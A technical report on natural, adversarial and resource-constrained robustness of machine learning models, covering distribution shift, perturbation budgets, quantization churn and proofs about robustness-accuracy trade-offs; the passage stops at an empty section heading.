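# Natural, adversarial and resource-constrained robustness of deployed machine learning models

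## The three notions and how they are defined

Robustness in machine learning is the degree to which a model keeps performing well when the conditions of its use differ from those in which its developers trained and tested it. Natural robustness concerns inputs that change without anyone intending it, as when a hospital buys new X-ray machines. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone alters on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. Resource-constrained robustness concerns models that run with fewer computing resources or on less reliable hardware than their developers tested, for example with numbers rounded to fewer bits, a deadline of a few milliseconds, or a chip that occasionally miscalculates. The first two terms are established and have a large literature. The third is a looser label for research that mostly goes on under the headings of model compression, hardware reliability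 and real-time computing.

### What an ordinary test score measures

In this report, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns an answer. Developers train it on examples that come with the right answer, or label, $y$. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss $L(f(x),y)$, which is large when the answer is bad. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training normally uses a smoother version that also depends on how much probability the model gave to the right label.

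What developers would like to make small is the expected loss, or risk, which is the average loss over everything the model might receive, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. If $P$ stands for the distribution of inputs and labels, the risk is

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)].$$

Nobody can compute this average because nobody has all the inputs. Developers estimate it from test data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. A model's clean accuracy is the share of test examples it answers correctly.

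The estimate holds only for inputs that come from $P$. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe good performance on such inputs as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that fails its ordinary test has little performance to preserve, but passing that test does not rule out failure when conditions change, for example when it snows.

### Inputs from a different distribution

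Suppose the inputs in use come from another distribution, $Q$. The model and the loss stay as they were, and the expected loss becomes

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(f(x),y)].$$

The closer $R_Q$ stays to $R_P$, the more naturally robust the model is to this shift. $Q$ comes from weather, new equipment or a different set of users, and nobody chooses it with the model in mind. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose training photographs come from a region with little snow. Testers who have no snowy photographs can white out patches of clear ones instead.

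Because $R_Q$ is an average, an input that causes a disaster once in a million hardly moves it. Averages also need weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions such as blur, fog and sensor noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim P}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

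In principle, each corruption counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the world, but those frequencies are hard to obtain, and the benchmark takes an unweighted average over 15 corruption types.

A model that loses less accuracy under shift is not necessarily more accurate on the shifted data. If fog lowers one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 80% and another's from 78% to 75%, the first loses more but is still the better classifier in fog. The second nonetheless gets the higher score, 0.96 against 0.84, on one measure that Ben Braiek and Khomh list, accuracy on shifted data divided by clean accuracy. Effective robustness also tries to account for clean accuracy, by subtracting the shifted accuracy that clean accuracy would lead one to expect from the shifted accuracy actually measured.

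### The worst input within a budget

An opponent has no need to change the whole distribution. It is enough to take one input and look for the alteration that does the most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the resulting loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the alteration and $S$ is the set of alterations open to the opponent. Without $S$ the problem would be empty, since anyone free to replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog can obtain the answer "dog". Usually $S$ contains every change up to some size $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

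Size here means a norm, a rule for measuring how far apart two inputs are. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) explains the common ones. The $L_0$ norm counts how many of the input's numbers differ, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. For a grayscale image with brightness from 0 to 255, an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 lets the opponent change every pixel by up to 8 levels, while an $L_0$ budget of 8 lets the opponent change up to eight pixels by any amount. A model can withstand one and fail under the other, so a figure for robust accuracy means little without its norm and budget.

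The formula takes the worst case for each input and then averages over inputs, and the order matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich, contrasting their own measure with the adversarial one, write the adversarial measure as $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$, where $b$ is the budget and the minimum is outside the probability. Read literally, this describes an opponent who must choose a single alteration and apply it to every image. Mądry and colleagues' opponent can choose a different alteration for each image, and so is always at least as strong.

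The same expression yields a training method. In adversarial training, the algorithm attacks the current training examples at every step and adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered versions right. For large networks, no attack is guaranteed to find the true maximum, so the input it finds may not be the worst one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget can alter the answer, give a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues call a network "naturally trained" if it learned from unaltered images, so the term does not imply robustness to natural changes such as fog.

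The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, which is harder to formalize. An altered input can stay within the budget and still have a different correct answer. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) separates three definitions that give different results in such cases. Suppose someone alters a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, and a model answers "3" before and "8" after. Corrupted-instance accuracy compares the new answer with the old label and counts an error. Prediction-change robustness compares it with the model's old answer and counts a change. Error-region accuracy compares it with the correct label for the altered input and counts no error. The three definitions mostly agree when budgets are small.

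### The same model under a different computation

So far $f$ itself has stayed fixed. Write $f_r$ for the build, the particular runnable version, that results from running $f$ under resource setting $r$. Its expected loss on ordinary inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f_r(x),y)],$$

and resource-constrained robustness is a matter of how close this stays to $R_P(f)$.

Engineers often choose $r$ to save memory, energy or money. Quantization stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 32. Pruning deletes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, so $f_r$ is a new network and the notation fits slightly less well.

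Hardware can also change the computation in ways the operator did not choose. If bits in memory flip at random, $f_r$ is itself random, and a tester has to average the loss over fault patterns as well as inputs. If an attacker can choose which bits flip, the tester takes the maximum loss over fault patterns instead of the average, as with altered inputs. When there is a deadline, a correct answer that arrives late may be useless, and the loss must then count lateness as an error. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models that run on robots and similar machines, calls accuracy and average speed weak predictors of real outcomes once timing, memory and heat constrain the system. For example, a processor that slows down when hot can have a good average speed and still miss deadlines.

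| | What changes | Who or what chooses the change | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural robustness | The distribution of inputs | Circumstance | Average over inputs from $Q$ |
| Adversarial robustness | The single input | An opponent, within a budget | Worst case for each input, then the average |
| Resource-constrained robustness | The computation | An engineer, or failing hardware | Average over inputs for each build, and over fault patterns where faults are random |

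Resource limits act on the model, while shift and attack act on what goes into it. The formulas therefore combine:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_r(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

When $Q=P$, $\epsilon=0$ and $r$ is the original configuration, this expression reduces to the ordinary risk. Any other choice describes a test that could be run, and each build needs its own test. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) applies the same structure to training by treating pruning and quantization as perturbations of the model and optimizing against them together with perturbations of the input.

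Robustness results for one build of a model do not reliably hold for another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reviews earlier studies that disagree on whether quantization helps against attack. Some found that it gives protection relative to full precision, while others found no reliable protection. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) combined pruning, adversarial inputs and weights stuck at zero in a small three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. Adversarial training made the network better at handling altered inputs but more sensitive to the stuck weights. A network this small provides little evidence about large ones, but the result shows that a gain on one measure does not always bring gains on the others.

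### A worked example, with invented numbers

The example uses a classifier in two versions, full precision and 4-bit, and two sets of 1,000 images, one ordinary and one shifted. All figures in the table are invented.

| Build | Right answers, ordinary images | Right answers, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 900 | 760 |
| 4-bit | 890 | 700 |

Compression reduces the number of correct answers by 10 on ordinary images, which many teams would accept for a much smaller model, but by 60 on shifted images. Shift alone reduces the full-precision build's total by 140, so adding the two separate losses would predict 750 correct answers for the 4-bit build on shifted images, but it gets 700. A team that tested compression and shift only separately would miss the 50 additional errors. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports a real case of this kind for vision models in robotics, where quantized models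 lost robustness under shift even though their clean accuracy had held up.

The 890 figure also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Suppose the 4-bit build gets 40 images wrong that the full-precision build got right, gets 30 right that the full-precision build got wrong, and gives a different wrong answer on 10 more. Accuracy falls by one point, but answers change on 80 images, a churn of 8%. If the 4-bit build had corrected 40 answers instead of 30, accuracy would not have changed and churn would have been 9%. *HiFA4* (2026) gives the change in accuracy as the number of answers helped minus the number hurt, divided by the number of inputs, so swaps between wrong answers don't affect it.

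Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured this on the image classifier ResNet-50 after converting it to 8 bits with the documented recipe for ONNX Runtime, a standard tool. Over 7,854 images, accuracy fell by 0.15 of a percentage point. The 8-bit build corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. In total, 4.07% of the answers changed, or about 320, so roughly a hundred changed from one wrong answer to another.

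Quantization corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils, even though there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains this for language models through the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Right answers tend to have wide margins, so the small errors that rounding introduces seldom change them. Wrong answers tend to have narrow margins and change more often, sometimes to the right answer. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found that changes were concentrated among uncertain answers. In one model, 16.3% of questions had a top probability below 0.7, and those questions accounted for between 86% and 100% of the changed answers, depending on the build.

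Authors define "flips" differently, so their counts need care to compare. Rane counts every changed answer. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so their figures run lower than churn would for the same pair of builds. They argue for counting changes because a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, and it isn't one if users see different answers after an update. But they concede that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the job.

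### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The three formulas share a pattern. Ben Braiek and Khomh take their definition of robustness from a more general account by Freiesleben and Grote, which has four parts: the target is what should stay stable, the modifier is what changes, the domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. The account is causal because it concerns what would happen if someone intervened on the modifier, even if no one does.

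For all three notions, the target is the model's performance. In natural robustness, the modifier is the distribution of inputs, and the domain might be snow, fog and two new cameras. In adversarial robustness, the modifier is the individual input, and the domain is every change within the budget. In resource-constrained robustness, the modifier is the computation, and the domain is a set of builds, fault rates or deadlines. With a tolerance of two points, the invented classifier is robust to 4-bit quantization on ordinary images, where it loses one point, but not on shifted images, where it loses six. The mathematics doesn't determine the tolerance, and Ben Braiek and Khomh note that it should be much smaller for a model used in clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

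Corruption robustness fits Freiesleben and Grote's definition except in one respect. Under their definition, a model is not robust if any single change in the domain ruins its performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average, so a model can score well while failing completely on one type of corruption. Testing for the stricter property requires checking the results for each type of corruption separately.

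Ben Braiek and Khomh also narrow the definition by counting only changes in the input data as modifiers, so it doesn't cover a quantized build. In the original definition, any step that comes before the target, from data collection to the running model, can be a modifier.

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, start from a different premise, that robustness should be independent of accuracy. On their definition, a classifier that answers "cat" to every image is as robust as possible. This separates whether a model's answers are stable from whether they are correct. Their definition uses the probability that the model's answer stays the same when an input is randomly altered. To model safety against attack, they count only the inputs for which this probability is 1. To model shift, they average the probability over inputs. They also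 prove that if a model is right on a share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs, the alteration changes the true label with probability at most $\eta$, and the model's answer changes with probability $\kappa$, then accuracy on altered inputs is at least $\alpha-\eta-\kappa$. For example, with 90% accuracy, 1% changed labels and 5% changed answers, accuracy on altered inputs is at least 84%.

The same reasoning applies to builds. Rounding a model's weights doesn't change the true labels, so accuracy can fall by at most the churn. For the invented 4-bit build on ordinary images, a churn of 8% would guarantee an accuracy of at least 82%, and the actual accuracy is 89%. Low churn therefore guarantees nearly unchanged accuracy, but accuracy can also stay the same when churn is high.

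### Other ways of dividing the field

Most surveys recognize only natural and adversarial robustness. Tocchetti and colleagues, who summarized 380 papers, called robustness "ill-defined" and named those two as its main branches. However, they define robustness in general as the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters. This definition describes a disturbed model receiving ordinary inputs, so it is closer to resource-constrained robustness than to either branch. Later work has continued to define robustness in terms of inputs. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines it by changes in input data, adversarial or not. Most of the 28 tools it catalogues deal with evasion attacks, in which someone alters the input to a trained model.

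Research on machine learning in medicine divides robustness more finely. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight concepts in 274 publications: altered inputs, missing data, label noise, imbalanced data, feature selection, model specification, domain shift and adversarial attacks. About half concern how developers build a model more than how it performs in use. None is compression, hardware failure or a time limit, although the review mentions medical models designed for smartphones.

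Engineers come closest to the threefold scheme. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) treats adversarial inputs, naturally corrupted inputs and hardware faults as separate problems. *Robust AI*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning systems, names system-level faults, input-level attacks and environmental shifts as its three pillars. Its attacks include data poisoning, the corruption of training data, which happens before there is a finished model to test. The chapter presents quantization as a way to keep a system running when resources are short, while losing 1% to 3% in accuracy. That is a fair description of why engineers use it, but the quantized model is a different build, and its accuracy loss on ordinary data doesn't show how well it handles snow or an attacker. Standards bodies and legislators have their own definitions.

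Resource-constrained robustness is the least settled of the three notions, and one can fairly object that it groups unlike things. It covers compression, which is deliberate and lasts as long as the build; faults, which are accidental and may occur only once; and limits on response time, which can change from one second to the next. In each case, the function in service differs from the one its developers tested, so the original test results need to be checked again. These conditions also tend to occur together. *Position Paper* (2026) describes local devices that run models as facing distribution shift, varied hardware and changing budgets over the same working life, and concludes that one fixed configuration is an incomplete answer. Because the grouping is so broad, no single score covers it. Accuracy at 4 bits, accuracy at a given rate of bit flips and the share of correct answers delivered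 on time are separate measurements, and a build can do well on any one of them and badly on the rest.

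## What mathematical proofs show about conflicts between the notions

Tests can show that a particular model gained robust accuracy and lost clean accuracy, but not whether a different model could have gained one without losing the other. A proof can sometimes settle that, given assumptions about the data or the model, but these tend to be strong. Most of the theorems concern linear models or artificial data, and researchers disagree mainly about how closely real images resemble that data.

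In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy against an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Adversarial training at that budget raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 79.6%. They then constructed an artificial problem in which no training method can avoid such a loss.

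### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Each input in the problem has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

The first feature gives the right label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the others is a noisy number whose mean is slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other. If these means are $\pm\eta$ with $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. But averaging many weak features reduces the noise. The average of 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, which makes it much more accurate than the first feature.

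An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature. The average then has mean $-0.03y$, and the same rule is wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

The theorem covers every classifier, not only the averaging rule. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then robust accuracy against this budget is at most

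$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof uses only two numbers to describe the classifier. Let $A$ be how often it predicts the opposite label when the first feature and the weak features point to the same label. Let $B$ be how often it predicts the first feature's label when they point to different labels. On unaltered inputs, the weak features always come from the right label's distribution, so a disagreement means the first feature is wrong. The clean error is therefore $pA+(1-p)B$, which is at most $\delta$.

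The attack swaps the two distributions of weak features. With probability $p$, the first feature is right and the weak ones point the wrong way, so the classifier answers correctly only if it sides with the first feature. With probability $1-p$, everything points to the wrong label, and the classifier answers correctly only if it contradicts all of it. Accuracy under this attack is

$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B+pA\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

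where the first inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half.

With $p=0.95$, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it. Any clean accuracy beyond 95% must come from the weak features, and each extra point lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

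More data doesn't help, because the bound applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. Adversarial training finds the better compromise. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with a slightly larger $\eta$ and $p$ no higher than 0.975, a standard linear method has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while its adversarially trained version has clean and robust accuracy both equal to $p$.

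The attacker's budget matters a great deal. The bound assumes a budget of at least $2\eta$, just enough to make one label's weak features look exactly like the other's. In the numerical example, the averaging rule would have 93% robust accuracy against an attacker with a budget of $\eta/2$.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. An attacker can succeed because the model was already wrong on the unaltered input, or because the model was right but the input lay within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, where the answer changes. Hence

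$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The equation holds for any classifier and doesn't imply a conflict, since natural and boundary error can both be zero. Zhang and colleagues also give an example where the two do conflict. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of another stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that outputs $+1$ for every input has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible in this example.

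This conflict appears only if one scores an altered input against its original label. Moving a number into the next stripe changes its correct label. Error-region accuracy uses the new label, so by that measure the classifier that knows the stripes makes no errors.

The split also gives a training method, TRADES. Counts of errors change in jumps, which makes them hard to minimize directly, so Zhang and colleagues replace both terms with smoother upper bounds. If the sign of the score $f(X)$ is the model's answer and $\phi$ is a loss that is large for negative numbers, TRADES minimizes

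$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term is small when the classifier's answers are right, and the second is small when altered inputs get the same answers as the originals, right or wrong. Developers choose $\lambda$ to set the balance between the two terms. In the striped example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that labels the stripes correctly, and a very small $\lambda$ leads to the constant classifier. The method's theory includes a proof that the bound holds for every data distribution and that no tighter bound does. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 adversarial-image competition that received about 2,000 submissions.

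### Classes that are far apart

In both constructions, the two classes touch or overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) instead considers $r$-separated distributions, in which inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. It proves that every such distribution has a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at budget $r$.

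The classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and outputs the nearest one. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least $2r$ from the set of dogs. An alteration of size $r$ can increase the first distance to at most $r$ and reduce the second to no less than $r$, so the altered image is never closer to the dogs. The distances divided by $r$ are also Lipschitz, meaning that they can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of change in the input.

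Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in $L_\infty$ distance on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 brightness levels. The theorem requires a separation of only 16 levels for the usual budget of 8 levels. The other three collections were also separated enough once a few duplicates and very noisy images were removed. The classes in the construction with weak features are not separated, because their normal distributions extend indefinitely and overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

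That is a strong conclusion to draw from a proof that only shows a classifier exists. Using the classifier would require knowing every possible image of a cat. With only a sample of images, a new cat image may well be closer to a known dog image than to any known cat image. Separation between classes in a sample also doesn't guarantee separation in the full distribution, although Yang and colleagues argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare if test sets don't contain them.

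Their experiments suggest that the difficulty in practice is generalizing from training data to new data. An adversarially trained network had about 93% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images but 43.5% on its test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed such gaps. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, 96.7%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

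### Finite data and unlabelled data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) makes a simpler argument that accuracy and robustness are compatible: people classify an image the same way after an alteration they can't see, so they are already robust and accurate classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

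Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a shortage of data. They study linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. In their setting, clean error can rise even though a perfectly accurate and robust linear model exists and the extra examples that robust training adds are all correct.

Suppose a linear model has three features whose true weights are 1, 0 and some third number. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, which determines the third weight but not the other two. If training chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, it sets those two to zero. If the example $(1,1,0)$ is then added with its correct answer, 1, training sets both to one half. The first weight's error falls from 1 to one half, but the second's rises from 0 to one half. If the features are uncorrelated and the first two have mean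 squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in use, the expected squared error goes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$, which is larger when $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$.

The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight. Labelled examples are expensive, but unlabelled ones can replace many of them through robust self-training. Developers train an ordinary model on the labelled data, use it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then train a robust model on both. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, the robust model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

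The proof has a geometric interpretation. The robust model must fit the labelled data and give the same answer for every permitted alteration of an input. The sets of weights that satisfy these conditions form a flat surface, which contains the true weights. Self-training picks the point on this surface closest to the ordinary model, measuring distance by how much predictions differ on typical inputs. Moving to the nearest point on a flat surface can't increase the distance to any other point on it. The robust model is therefore no further from the true weights than the ordinary model is, so its clean error is no higher. Its robust error equals its clean error because alterations don't change its predictions.

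The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data. In practice, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images along with CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training improved both figures for both methods, and more than halved the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports a similar result for an artificial curve-fitting problem, where self-training removed most of the trade-off without additional human labels.

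The assumption of noiseless answers matters too. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, studied the limit of infinite data, with an attacker who may shift the whole distribution of inputs by a limited distance. For linear regression with weights $\theta$, they prove that the adversarial risk is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(y-x^{\top}\theta)^2]}+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2.$$

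Noise can keep the ordinary error above zero even at the weights that minimize it. In that case, shrinking those weights slightly barely changes the first term, which is at its minimum, but immediately reduces the second. The best weights under attack are therefore smaller than the best weights for ordinary use, however much data there is. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that there is no conflict when the two classes are Gaussian clusters and the attacker's budget is in the $L_2$ norm, because one linear classifier is then optimal both for ordinary use and under attack.

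### Spurious features as protection against attack

Adversarial training can also make a model less robust to natural shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi analyse this effect for linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022). They divide the features into core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. In a photograph of a cow, the animal is a core feature and the grass is a spurious one.

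An attacker who may change the input by $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm can move a linear model's prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$. Here $q$ is the dual norm, defined by $1/p+1/q=1$. The attacker will always push the prediction away from the right answer, so the squared error on one input becomes

$$\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

If the inputs and the noise are Gaussian, the average over all inputs is

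$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary expected squared error, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$. Adversarial training thus adds a penalty on the size of the weights, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure that size. Against an $L_2$ attack it is the ordinary length of the list of weights. Against an $L_1$ attack, where the budget limits the sum of all changes, it is the largest single weight. Against an $L_\infty$ attack it is the sum of the weights, ignoring signs.

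The effect appears in a case with two features, where the answer is the first feature plus a little noise and the second feature is an exact copy of the first. A weight of 1 on the first feature gives the same predictions as a weight of one half on each. The table uses invented values: a feature variance of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and a budget of 0.1.

| Attack | Size of weights, original only | Size of weights, split | Adversarial loss, original only | Adversarial loss, split |
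|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| $L_2$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| $L_\infty$ | 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The split model is safer under an $L_1$ or $L_2$ attack because the attacker has to spread the budget over two features. An $L_\infty$ budget limits only the largest change, so the attacker can change both features by the full amount, and splitting doesn't make the model safer.

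Ordinary training does not favor the original feature over an exact copy. If noise of variance 0.01 is added to the copy, the ordinary squared error is 0.010 for the model that uses only the original and 0.0125 for the model that splits its weight between the two. The split model still has the lower adversarial loss under the $L_2$ attack, 0.030 against 0.036, but it has the higher loss under the $L_\infty$ attack, 0.040 against 0.036. Whether adversarial training shifts weight toward the spurious feature can therefore depend entirely on the norm.

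The split model becomes less accurate when the second feature stops copying the first. Suppose that in a new setting the second feature still has variance 1 but is unrelated to the first. The squared error of the model that uses only the original feature stays at 0.01, while that of the split model rises to 0.51.

$L_\infty$ training can also increase reliance on spurious features. If the spurious feature is three times the original, a weight of one third on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the original. This reduces the sum of the weights from 1 to one third, so adversarial training moves all the weight to the spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations with five correlated features. Larger budgets increased reliance on spurious features under $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks, but under $L_\infty$ attacks only when the spurious features had the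 larger scale.

The theorem gives the exact loss for linear models with Gaussian data. It does not apply directly to neural networks, but Moayeri and colleagues also found experimentally that adversarially trained classifiers relied more on image backgrounds. The linear result refutes the general claim that adversarial training removes spurious features. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues help predict the label, and adversarial training discards them because they are easy to alter. When a spurious feature is hard to alter, adversarial training can favor models that use it.

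### Random noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that networks' weakness to random noise and their weakness to tiny chosen alterations are closely connected. The two seem to have little to do with each other because tiny chosen alterations fool most networks, while random noise does so only when its variance is very large, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*.

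For a linear classifier, the connection is exact. The decision boundary is a flat surface at some distance $D$ from the image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier makes an error when this number exceeds $D$. If the error rate is $\mu$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, then $\mu=\Phi(-D/\sigma)$, and so

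$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the typical length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 39, roughly 167 times the distance to the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the ratio is about 24. An attacker can succeed with a much smaller change than the noise because all of it can go in the direction that affects the answer, whereas almost all of the noise is in directions that don't.

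The formula need not hold for a neural network, because the network's boundary is curved. Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors an attack could find for several networks, and for most images the distances were close to those predicted. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were further away than predicted. For most of these networks, the nearest adversarial errors are therefore about as close as one would expect from the error rate in noise.

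One version of the result holds for every classifier and limits the distance from a noisy image, rather than the clean one, to the nearest error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the geometry of the normal distribution, the median of this distance is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ when the error rate in noise, $\mu$, is below one half. A flat boundary attains this limit. With $\sigma=0.1$, a developer who wants half of all noisy images to be at least 0.5 from the nearest error needs an error rate in noise below about 3 in 10 million.

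Robustness to noise and robustness to attack therefore support each other, at least in the $L_2$ norm. Clean accuracy can still fall, because the theorem concerns noisy images. The relationship also doesn't extend to all natural changes. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved results on noise and blur, but under the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary one 85.7%. Even for noise, one network for handwritten digits was an exception. It became more robust to small attacks without getting better at noisy images, and its boundary didn't fit the linear approximation.

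In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare neural networks with optimal classifiers and prove that a network's robustness can get worse as the number of input dimensions grows.

### Weight concentrated in a few directions

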